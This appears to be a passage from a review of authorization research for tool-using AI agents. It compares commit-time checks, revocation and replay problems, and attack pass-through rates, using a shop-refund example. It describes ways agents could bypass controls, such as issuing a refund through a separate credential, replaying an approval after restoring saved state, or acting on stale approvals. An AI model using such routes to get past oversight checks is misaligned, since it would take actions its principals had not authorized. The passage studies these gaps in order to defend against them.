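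That was a single run, so the researchers also tested 300 scripted cases. Checking the file's version when the agent acted blocked all 160 changes that would have overwritten newer work and allowed all 140 valid ones. They note that a fixed time limit can't replace this check, because a short limit cancels approvals that a reviewer took time to consider, while a long one still allows an overwrite if somebody edits the file quickly.

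*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version number for the facts and decisions behind an authorization. Withdrawing an approval can advance the number, and a service then rejects any action authorized under the old number. This is a simple way to signal that something has changed, as long as the service can get the current number.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a similar check that Shu built, called BSC-R. In Shu's own test, BSC-R allowed all 5,899 valid actions and none of the 4,403 invalid ones. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by another group, it let through 25%. The failures mostly involved facts that BSC-R didn't represent, such as where a piece of data had come from.

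Shu also tested a reimplemented commit check, called "CommitGuard", which let through 44.5% of the same attacks. Santos-Grueiro discusses CommitGuard as a version of commit-time authorization but notes that its policy and service differed from CommitGate's. The 44.5% therefore doesn't measure CommitGate's performance, although CommitGate would presumably also miss attacks that depend on facts its policy leaves out.

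In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) wrote both the attacks and the system that stopped all of them, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The system follows data and permissions through every component between the user's request and the final action. For example, if a payment is addressed to a merchant's nickname and another program replaces the nickname with a bank account number, the system requires signed evidence that the account belongs to that nickname.

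When Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY on different cases, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had reached version 8. But when an action takes effect, CONTINUITY rechecks whether the original approval has been revoked, so it refuses some actions that a reservation would allow. A buyer can't tell from either system's perfect score which facts the other one checks.

### Choosing which facts to check

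Whoever writes the policy has to decide what would invalidate an approval. If the shop's policy covers the order's version but not the customer's fraud status, a fraud warning that arrives after the manager's approval won't stop the refund. By Santos-Grueiro's count, every commit-time policy would include the missing fact in 14 of the 17 coding-agent advisories described earlier, but in the other three the policy's writer would have to add it specifically.

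A required grant can still be too loose if it doesn't specify the action it authorizes. In one test, the grants contained only a version number, so CommitGate and the atomic check both accepted a grant issued for a different action. Putting the whole action into the signed grant fixed this.

Checking too much causes needless refusals. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of a whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read blocked the approved action. In another test, counters covering a whole service blocked all nine harmless actions, while narrower checks allowed all nine and still stopped the six harmful ones. Similarly, an early version of Shu's BSC-R refused valid actions because another program had recreated the same permission under a new internal identifier.

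*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reports a larger loss in task success. Its system also checks the exact request and the current state of the service when the agent acts. The strictest setting, which required an exact match with a list of approved actions, reduced the agents' success on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate comparison, agents completed nine or ten more harmless tasks under a looser setting, and the researchers observed no unsafe actions.

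Each refusal may also trigger another approval request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests lead to broad "remember my approval" permissions, the kind of trust record a strict policy was supposed to replace. The shop could reduce this risk by having the refund service look up routine facts itself and asking the manager again only when something relevant to the decision has changed.

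### Requests that bypass the check or are already under way

The check protects only actions that pass through it. If the shop's agent also has a password for the payment company's website, it can issue a refund there without a reservation. Santos-Grueiro's proofs, which the Lean program has checked, assume that no such route exists and that the service checks and acts in one atomic step.

Some tools give an agent no way to make sure that an approval still applies at the moment it acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, examined a GitHub tool that lets agents merge proposed code through MCP. After an agent gets approval for one version of the code, somebody may change it before the merge. GitHub's API can refuse to merge code that no longer matches the reviewed version, but the MCP tool couldn't request this check. In a controlled test, it merged code that differed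 from the approved version. An agent limited to that tool could reread the code just before merging, but it couldn't rule out a change between that reading and the merge.

The same study found that in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers, a request that had already passed its permission check could still write data after every server had applied a revocation. An administrator could therefore believe that access had ended while an old request was still pending. Santos-Grueiro added a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. This worked for the type of write tested.

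Companies that rely on outside services can't always add a gate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted, because only the service handling the request can stop it. The survey adds that checks on individual agents can miss a shared limit. Two of the shop's agents might each have permission to spend the last $500 of the same refund budget. The budget service would have to reserve the money for one agent so that the other couldn't spend it too.

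A lost reply creates another difficulty. If the payment company makes the $480 refund but the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may try again and the customer may be paid twice. AID-Guard keeps the original approval reserved until it knows the outcome. It allows a second request only with evidence that the first had no effect and a block that prevents the first from taking effect later. In tests with the payment company Stripe and another outside service, Tong and colleagues found no duplicates. Services that can't provide this evidence have to leave the outcome uncertain and wait.

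Agent frameworks often don't keep records reliable enough to prevent repeated actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that five of the agent runtimes it examined could execute one approval twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state and resumed the run. It attributes this to approvals lacking their own single-use number or expiry time. The service that makes the change should keep the record of used approvals, because restoring the agent's saved state doesn't erase the service's records.

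### A valid approval for a bad action

Commit-time authorization mainly defends against stale trust records. It can also narrow an overly broad approval by requiring an exact action, but it does little against a poisoned approval. The proofs assume that the people and programs issuing approvals are honest and give each justification a unique identifier. If the approval service wrongly attached approval 3's grant to version 8 of the ticket, CommitGate would accept the result as a complete justification.

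An honest person can also approve the wrong action. Zheng and Yang say that CONTINUITY doesn't try to prove that the user's request was right or that trusted sources told the truth. Suppose the shop's manager approves the $480 refund because a summary left out the word "unverified" from the customer's claim. The approval is still valid, the order hasn't changed and the amount matches, so the refund service pays the money. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the claim before the manager approves the refund.
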